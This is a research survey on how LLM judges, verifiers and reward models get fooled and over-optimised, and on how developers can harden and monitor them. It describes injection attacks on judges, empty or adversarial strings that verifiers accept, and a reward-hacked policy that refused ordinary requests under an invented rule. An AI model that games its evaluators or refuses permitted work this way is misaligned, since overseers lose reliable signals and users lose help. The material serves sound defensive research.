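A developer can change how a scalar reward model scores text only by changing its weights. An LLM judge is more flexible. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* defines it as a function R = P_θ(X, C), where R is the verdict, θ stands for the model's weights, X is the text to grade, and C is the context, which holds the instructions, the grading criteria and sometimes worked examples. A developer can turn a judge of politeness into a judge of safety by rewriting the context, without any training. The judge can also write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict.

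However, the model reads X and C as a single stream of tokens, so it may treat part of a response as instructions. In one study that the survey covers, attacks that exploit this succeeded 50% to 68% of the time on average against open models, and 27% to 44% against the older commercial models GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Attackers got past individual defences 32% to 67% of the time. The best defence was a committee of seven different models, which cut the success rate to 10% to 19%.

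The judge's context is a weak point even when the response contains no instructions. In a benchmark of 15 attacks on 12 models, changing only the prompt template shifted a judge's resistance to attack by up to 40 percentage points. A robustness result may therefore not hold after a developer rewrites the prompt.

In another study, researchers changed only the wording of the grading criteria. The judge still did well on the usual benchmarks, but its accuracy on harmlessness in the targeted domain fell by up to 27.9%. Independent evaluators rated the altered criteria higher than the originals, so an ordinary review would probably have missed the problem.

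### Judges as measuring instruments

Safety researchers use judges to count how often attacks on chatbots succeed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* identifies three ways this work differs from the tests that developers use to validate judges. Attacks can distort a chatbot's output, each chatbot has its own style, and some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise.

The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open chatbots, using 100 harmful requests. Because most attacks end in a plain refusal, people labelled only the responses that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 of these themselves and paid others to label 4,272 more. Labellers rated how far each response complied with the request, whether or not its instructions would work. They rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) as harmful.

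Four other judges then graded a subset in which half the responses were harmful, and on average they did only slightly better than guessing. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unaltered requests, one widely used judge was right 45% of the time. Changing the threshold for a "harmful" verdict would not have helped much. For one judge, a harmful response scored higher than a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

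These figures understate judges' overall accuracy because the set leaves out easy refusals. It also includes only responses that one judge had already flagged, correctly or not, and similar judges are likely to share that judge's mistakes. The figures still matter because published attack-success rates depend on responses flagged this way.

The researchers corrected reported attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. For example, a reported success rate of 90% from a judge with 22% precision becomes about 20%. In one comparison, a best-of-n attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest corrected rate. It could accumulate false positives over as many as 10,000 variations of each request.

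Collecting several flagged responses for each request makes the result more reliable. At a precision of 22%, at least one of ten flagged responses would be harmful 92% of the time if the judge's errors were independent. They often aren't, since a judge may misclassify every response to a particular request.

Combining the four judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Using several judges can help against text written to fool one of them, but it can't correct a mistake they all make. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%. That figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the requests by the judges' accuracy on the same data. They didn't test adversarially trained chatbots, whose unusual outputs may be even harder to judge.

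### Verifiers that accept empty answers

An answer verifier can be fooled, even though its job seems easier because it only has to compare a response with a known correct answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a weakness discovered when a training run collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only short opening phrases, which the verifier marked as correct.

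In one test, a range of judges graded ten responses with no content, such as a punctuation mark or a generic opening. Averaged over five sets of questions, LLaMA3-70B accepted 80.6% of them, GPT-4o 14.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%.

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues added examples of wrong answers to an existing training set of 160,000 graded answers. They took 20,000 of its questions, had a language model write a solution to each, kept only the first sentence and labelled it wrong. None of these sentences matched the ten test responses. The table compares three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. Agreement with people is scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the last two columns give accuracy on an ordinary grading benchmark and its harder version.

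| Training | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case | Agreement with people | Benchmark | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier training | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 89.05% | 80.2% |
| Graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 95.00% | 82.5% |
| Graded answers and failure cases | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 94.45% | 84.4% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary verifier training. The failure cases removed most of what remained, with little effect on ordinary grading.

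Changing the prompt can also help. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and left only the response and the correct answer, a 72-billion-parameter model's false-positive rate on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 78.7% to 2.8%. On a set of general reasoning problems, where a judge often needs to see the question, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

### Searching for failures the designer hasn't seen

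*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) replaced the hand-picked list with a search. The search uses a judge's next-token predictions to propose short strings that are likely to appear where a response would go, then keeps those that change the verdict from "no" to "yes". Because these strings are fairly probable, a policy could plausibly write them during training.

Across six general-purpose judges and four datasets, at least one string fooled the judge on more than 90% of the questions in 22 of the 24 combinations. This is a worst case, because each string replaced the whole response and the attacker could try hundreds of them. Strings added to the end of a wrong solution had an average success rate of 0% to 58.1%, depending on the judge.

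The search also showed that the earlier repair was narrow. On MATH, the new strings fooled Zhao and colleagues' hardened verifier on 9.6% of questions, compared with 10.8% for the version trained without failure cases.

Li and colleagues then used the strings to train each judge on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers in untidy formats. The other half mixed wrong answers, strings on their own, and strings inside plausible solutions. In the table, "as found" means that common types of string dominated the training data, while "balanced" means that each of nine types got equal exposure. The new strings came from searches on other families of models.

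| Judge | Training | Fooled by known strings | Fooled by new strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | None | 99.1% | 30.4% |
| Omni-Judge | As found | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| Omni-Judge | Balanced | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | None | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | As found | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | Balanced | 3.8% | 0.6% |

For Omni-Judge, a specialised mathematics judge, two types of string made up 230 of the 265 used for training. Training on this unbalanced set protected the judge completely against those strings but not at all against new ones. Variety mattered more than quantity, since training on ten strings spread across the types cut the success rate of new strings to 4.0%, but with fifty strings, most of them from two types, the rate was 99.9%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact figures may not be repeatable.

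The hardened judges still accepted at least 99.9% of correct answers, but those answers were formatted like the training examples. For a better test, Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small policy on MATH problems, ten times with the original Qwen3-30B as the judge and ten times with a version hardened on the strings as found. The average number of wrong answers rewarded per run fell from 655 to 42, out of 8,000. Five of the ten runs with the original judge had at least 200 such errors, but none of the runs with the hardened judge did. The policy's accuracy rose from 15.4% to 19.0%, so the hardened judge was not too strict to be useful.

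A verifier that resists a set of adversarial strings can still be exploited during training. The strings fooled another verifier on less than 4% of questions in every dataset, yet all five policies trained against it collapsed. The policies wrote unfinished solutions, and the verifier filled in the missing answer and marked it correct.

### Does reasoning protect a judge?

Zhao and colleagues tested whether LLM judges are harder to fool when they reason step by step before grading and the verdict is a majority vote over five attempts. The share of empty answers accepted fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for a 72-billion-parameter model but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

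Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold standard" in place of people. They trained smaller judges to reproduce the scores, from 0 to 9, that it gave to responses. Some judges gave a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning, then improved through reinforcement learning. Policies were then trained against the smaller judges, and the gold standard graded the results on 1,000 new prompts.

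Policies exploited every judge that didn't reason. Scores from the training judge climbed towards 9, while scores from the gold standard eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and neither a penalty for drifting from the starting model nor a grading guide written by the gold standard prevented it.

The experiments don't explain why these judges failed so quickly, but poor accuracy on ordinary responses doesn't seem to be the cause. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold standard, the 14-billion-parameter judge with a grading guide scored 89.7, and the best reasoning judge, with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.3.

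The gold standard's scores for policies trained with the reasoning judges kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 updates and then much faster. One of these policies had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule against them and add text praising the refusal. The gold standard gave these useless responses high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its prompt to target the pattern.

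The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a fixed baseline. The policy had only 8 billion weights but scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, used similar means to score 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts. Policies built from two other starting models scored lower.

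Reasoning alone did not produce the high gold-standard scores. A 4-billion-parameter judge that learned to reason without imitating the gold standard agreed with it almost as well as one that had imitated it (85.1 against 85.9), but policies exploited it in the usual way. Judges that imitated shorter reasoning also gave worse results on average. A likely explanation is that a judge that copies the gold standard's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to exploit one can exploit the other. The rising scores are therefore poor evidence that reasoning makes a judge robust. People discovered what had happened only by reading the responses.

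Reasoning is expensive as well. The judges ran on 32 chips, as many as the policy training itself.

### How judges age

Even without an attack, a judge can fall behind as the models it grades improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured this with two groups of models. The older, weaker group solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and the newer, stronger group solved 42% to 50%. A judge saw one correct and one incorrect solution from the same model and had to pick the correct one in both possible orders, so random guessing would score 25%. These are the results for one judge with 8 billion weights:

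| Judge's training data | Weaker models' solutions | Stronger models' solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8% | 29.1% |
| Weaker models' solutions | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Stronger models' solutions | 58.8% | 60.9% |

The judge trained on weaker models' solutions lost 3.5 points when it graded stronger models' solutions, but the untrained judge lost 4.7. Much of the drop may therefore occur because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. The gain from retraining is a better measure of how outdated a judge has become. This judge gained 7.6 points, the most in the study, while other judges and training methods gained as little as 0.3 points on the same problems. Gains were smaller on a broader set of multiple-choice questions.

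Retraining usually did little harm to a judge's grading of older models, and in this case it improved it. The retrained judge had more trouble with unfamiliar questions, scoring 60.9% on them compared with 67.3% on new solutions to questions it had trained on. A test that reuses training questions will therefore overstate a judge's ability.

### Training a verifier against a misleading prover

One way to keep a verifier's training data current is to train it in rounds with the model it grades. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct without seeing the answer. A much larger model, the prover, earned reward for writing solutions that convinced the verifier and were correct in its helpful role or incorrect in its "sneaky" role.

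In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture of solutions from all earlier rounds, much as in fictitious play, and then trained the prover against it. The sneaky prover needed more and more training to find convincing wrong solutions, and its mistakes became subtler.

Kirchner and colleagues also tested the verifiers against separately trained attackers. After the initial round, no attacker succeeded within 8,000 updates against a verifier trained with a hundredth as much computation as the prover. A verifier with a thousandth as much remained vulnerable to some attackers until round four. But a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

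The training also made the helpful prover's solutions easier for people to check. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged them more accurately in later rounds. A prover rewarded only for correct answers solved more problems, but its solutions became hard to follow.

The labels in this game are reliable because the problems have known answers, so a program can check whether a convincing solution is wrong. Kirchner and colleagues left problems without known answers to future work.

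## Running an evaluator while a model is optimised against it

After hardening an evaluator, a developer must decide how far to let the policy move from its starting point, how many evaluators to combine, when to collect new labels and when to stop optimising. These decisions depend on how much the policy can be optimised against the evaluator before higher scores no longer indicate better responses.

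### The over-optimisation law

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a model is optimised against a reward model. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on comparisons labelled by the large one. They then optimised against the small models and used the large model's score as a measure of true quality.

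They measured optimisation by the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. To compute it, take the policy's responses, find how many times more probable each one has become, and average the logarithms. If every response has become about 55 times as probable, the KL divergence is log 55, or 4. Writing d for its square root, they found that quality followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and

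d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon the reward model's errors overtake the gains.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25. With best-of-n selection, quality is then d − 0.25d², where d is the square root of the KL divergence. It peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. The KL divergence of best-of-n selection is log n − (n − 1)/n, so quality peaks at about n = 147 and returns to zero at about n = 24 million. Selecting the best of 16 samples gives 90% of the peak gain, and selecting the best of 1,000, which is past the peak, still gives 95%.

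With the same constants in the reinforcement-learning formula, quality would peak at d ≈ 20 and return to zero at d ≈ 55. In the experiments, reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to reach the same quality, so a developer can't find a safe KL limit with one method and apply it to the other.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation against them could go further before the true score began to fall. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Gao and colleagues warned that the formula may not hold for policies capable of deliberately manipulating their evaluator.

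### Later tests

The finding that quality rises and then falls is better established than the exact shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the limit depends on the number of comparisons, M, used to train the reward model. In a simplified model where the quality of responses follows a bell curve, they proved that the gain over the starting policy is at most

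σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the largest KL divergence allowed, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of N draws from a bell curve is typically about σ√(2 log N) above the average. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the most a policy can do is pick the best of those. Raising K far above log(pM) therefore gives the policy more room to exploit the evaluator's errors without increasing the achievable gain.

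Extra data therefore raises the limit slowly. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases √log M by only about 25%. In tests where a 70-billion-weight model supplied the labels instead of people, √log M fitted the peak quality with an R² of 0.95 to 0.99, while √M never exceeded 0.80. On the smallest reward model, log M did nearly as well as √log M, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human labels or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

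An LLM judge's accuracy on a fixed test set, like a reward model's, is a poor guide to how much optimisation it can withstand. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a judge of short stories and raised its agreement with a larger reference judge from 60.0% to 83.2%. A policy trained against the improved judge reached a rating of 803 from the reference judge but fell to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained against the original judge was rated 542. The improved judge was therefore more useful only if the developer stopped training early enough. But the reference judge is itself a model, and a follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

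### Limiting drift

A KL penalty subtracts c · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) from the reward, where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes response y, π₀(y) is the starting model's probability, and c sets the strength. With c = 0.1, a response that has become 1,000 times as probable loses 0.69 points. The policy is still trained after the evaluator and can adapt to it, but the penalty limits how far the policy moves from the starting model.

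Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did no more than early stopping would have done. Quality depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty, though they noted that this result could depend on their training settings. When Beigi and colleagues used a KL penalty with an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, sycophancy fell from 67.6% to 53.8%, but helpfulness also fell from 79.2 to 70.1. The penalty discourages good changes as well as bad ones because it doesn't distinguish between them.

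A policy can learn some exploits with very little drift from the starting model. If the starting model opens one response in 1,000 with a certain phrase and the policy learns to open every response with it, that change adds only log 1,000, or about 6.9, to the KL divergence. Policies trained by reinforcement learning can reach a KL divergence of 200 or more, so a limit loose enough to allow useful learning may not prevent such an exploit. If quality falls while the KL divergence is well within its limit, an exploit of this kind may be the cause.

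### Combining several reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine reward models: take the mean score, take the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. Suppose five models score an exploit and a sound response as follows.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
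| Exploit | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 4.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Sound | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The exploit gets the higher mean score because one model badly overrates it, while the other two methods rank the sound response higher. Taking the lowest score works as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the exploit. The policy then has to find a response that every model overrates, which is hard only if the models make different mistakes.

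Models with shared training tend to make the same mistakes. To measure this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then turned each into five reward models (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023). All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

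They then used groups of five reward models to select summaries. A larger reward model scored the selected summaries above the starting policy's 90% of the time when the five had different pretraining, 87.3% when they differed only in later training, and 85.3% when a single model made the selection. But pretraining five models is expensive, and running any group of five takes five times the computation of running one.

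Even in the more varied groups, the models shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot against one such group, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. The researchers attribute this to the policy moving far from the training data, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

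Averaging the scores of several models reduces their individual errors but not the errors they share. If each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, each with a variance of 1, the average of k models has an error variance of 1 + 1/k. Five models reduce it from 2 to 1.2, and a hundred reduce it only to 1.01. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as models are added, the policy converges to the one that suits their average score, including any bias they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement between models can't reveal a shared error either. A developer should therefore also track simple features of the responses, such as length and format, and investigate if they move far outside the range in the preference data.

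### Collecting fresh labels

A developer can pause training, have people compare the current policy's responses, and retrain the reward model on those comparisons before optimising the policy further.

The over-optimisation law gives a rough estimate of the benefit of using a fresh reward model in each round. If a policy covers a distance d in k equal rounds and the constants stay the same, quality rises by βd log k more than it would in a single round. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 20, one round raises quality by 5.0, while four rounds of distance 5 raise it by 3.0 each, or 12 in total. This assumes that distances add up across rounds and that each new reward model is as good relative to its policy as the first was.

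*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on small models, with a larger reward model in place of human labellers. In the first round, the quality score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round the score stayed positive, though some over-optimisation remained. Most methods gained little after the third round.

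Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones, but training the reward model then takes more compute every round. Restarting the policy from its original version each time was most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, it often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, partly because its responses had lost their variety. If the two responses in each new pair are nearly identical, more labelling won't help much, and the developer should go back to an earlier policy.

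### Keeping an evaluator out of training

A rising score from the training evaluator is almost no evidence of success, because training raises that score whether or not the responses improve. Suppose the score rises in 99% of the runs that improve a policy and in 95% of the runs that make it worse. A rise then multiplies the odds of improvement by only 0.99/0.95, or 1.04. If a separate evaluator's score rises in 90% of the good runs and 20% of the bad ones, a rise multiplies the odds by 4.5. The separate evaluator can be more informative even if it is just as flawed, because the policy was not trained against it.

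Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained chatbots on medical and scientific questions. An LLM judge marked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Three stronger judges from different companies marked the same answers, but their scores were not used in training. In all four main runs, the training judge's score peaked at the last checkpoint or the one before it, even when the stronger judges' score had peaked much earlier. With a weak training judge on medical questions, the share of criteria newly credited by that judge but rejected by all three stronger judges rose from 39% to 65%.

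A separate evaluator can still use the same instructions as the training evaluator. In another medical run, with a better training judge, the three stronger judges preferred the trained chatbot on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original chatbot on 78.4% without it. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for criteria that rewarded answers for including something, and the trained chatbot's answers had become more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise.

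Training on the same preference data causes a similar problem. Eisenstein and colleagues saw more reward hacking when they graded policies with a language model not trained on that data than with a large reward model trained on it.

The gap between two evaluators' scores is hard to interpret by itself, because one may simply be stricter. In *SeekJudge* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, one judge's pass rate stayed well below that of a rule-based check throughout training, while another judge's rose 30.1 points as the check's rose only 5.1. To account for differences in strictness, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) suggests subtracting the gap at the start of training from later gaps and reporting both scores. The clearest warning sign is a rise in the training evaluator's score while the separate evaluator's score falls.

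Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, ran a separate judge every 20 steps on medical questions unlike those used in training. The score it gave peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. A judge that is always too strict or too lenient would shift the whole curve but would not make it rise and then fall. A judge whose errors change with the policy could produce that pattern, so people should still read some of the responses.

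The separate judge cost 20 times as much per word as the training judge, so developers run such judges only occasionally. Mahmoud and colleagues tested a signal that needs no judge. They had the policy write answers with access to the rubric, then measured how much less probable those answers were without it. This difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked. But it measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't detect anything the rubric omits.

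A separate evaluator also becomes less reliable the more it is used to choose checkpoints. The checkpoint it scores highest will tend to look better than it is, as with early stopping for image classifiers, and repeating this choice over many runs favours policies that happen to exploit the evaluator. The final test needs another evaluator, preferably people, whose verdicts did not influence earlier choices.

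### Limiting feedback and tries

A policy that learns less about its evaluator has more difficulty adapting to it. In best-of-n selection, the developer can draw fewer samples or select less strictly. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a softer rule that picks higher-scoring responses more often but not always. It might pick responses with scores of 2, 1 and 0 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, respectively. When the reward model is imperfect, some intermediate strictness gives the best guarantee.

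In reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues hid a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each step, using the same subset for every response to a prompt, so that the policy couldn't know which criteria would count. Late in training, the separate judge's average score on science questions was 50.4% without hiding, 56.8% with 30% hidden and 57.4% with 50% hidden. On medical questions, the scores were 28.2%, 29.2% and 30.1%. The method slowed the decline in scores but didn't stop it. With half the criteria hidden, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without hiding.

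Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same habit and each independently has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. Hiding similar criteria as a group raises this to 50%.

Returning a verdict instead of a score also reduces the feedback, but policies have learned to exploit verifiers that output only "yes" or "no". All these limits slow useful learning too. If the separate evaluator's score rises more slowly but peaks no higher and then falls just as far, the limits have only delayed the exploitation.

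### A worked procedure

This example uses the reward model R from the earlier threat model, with its planned run of 2,000 updates. The numbers below are illustrative, and a developer should adjust them according to how serious a mistake would be.

1. **Set up the tests.** Choose a separate judge, H, from a different model family, with different training data and without R's grading instructions. Have people check a sample of its verdicts. Set aside 600 prompts for monitoring and 400 for the final test, and use neither set for training.
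2. **Rehearse without training.** For 200 other prompts, generate 1,000 responses each and let R pick the best of 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,000. If H doesn't prefer the best of 64 to the best of 4, harden R further before going on.
3. **Start the run with a mild KL penalty.** Save the policy every 50 updates. If there is money for several reward models with different pretraining, use the lowest of their scores.
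4. **Check every saved policy.** On the monitoring prompts, record R's average score, how often H prefers the policy's response to the starting model's, the KL divergence, and the length and format of responses. Have people read 30 responses, mostly ones that R scores far above the starting model's. The whole run needs 24,000 verdicts from H, against 512,000 scores from R. If H costs 20 times as much per response, monitoring costs about as much as R's scoring.
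5. **Stop the run if any of these happens.**
   - H's preference rate is more than 6 points below its best at two checks in a row. With 600 prompts, 6 points is about twice the standard error of the difference between two checks.
   - Readers find the same exploit in three or more of the 30 responses, whatever the scores are.
   - Length or format moves outside the range in the preference data, and people don't prefer the new responses.
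   - The KL divergence passes a limit set in advance from short trial runs.
   - The run reaches 2,000 updates.
6. **Go back to the best policy, not the last one.** Suppose H prefers the policy 66% of the time at update 800, then 61%, 59% and 58% at the next three checks. The last two are both more than 6 points below the best, so the run stops at update 950, and the developer keeps the policy from update 800.
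7. **Refresh R if the policy isn't good enough yet.** Have people compare about 2,000 new pairs of that policy's responses, including the exploits that readers found. Add them to all the earlier data, retrain and harden R, and restart from the original model. Stop after three rounds unless the third brought a clear gain under H.
8. **Run the final test once.** People compare the chosen policy with the original model on the 400 unused prompts, without knowing which is which. Accept the policy only if they prefer it at least 55% of the time, which is two standard errors above an even split. If it fails, any later version needs a new set of prompts, because choosing a version by its results on the old set would turn that set into another target.
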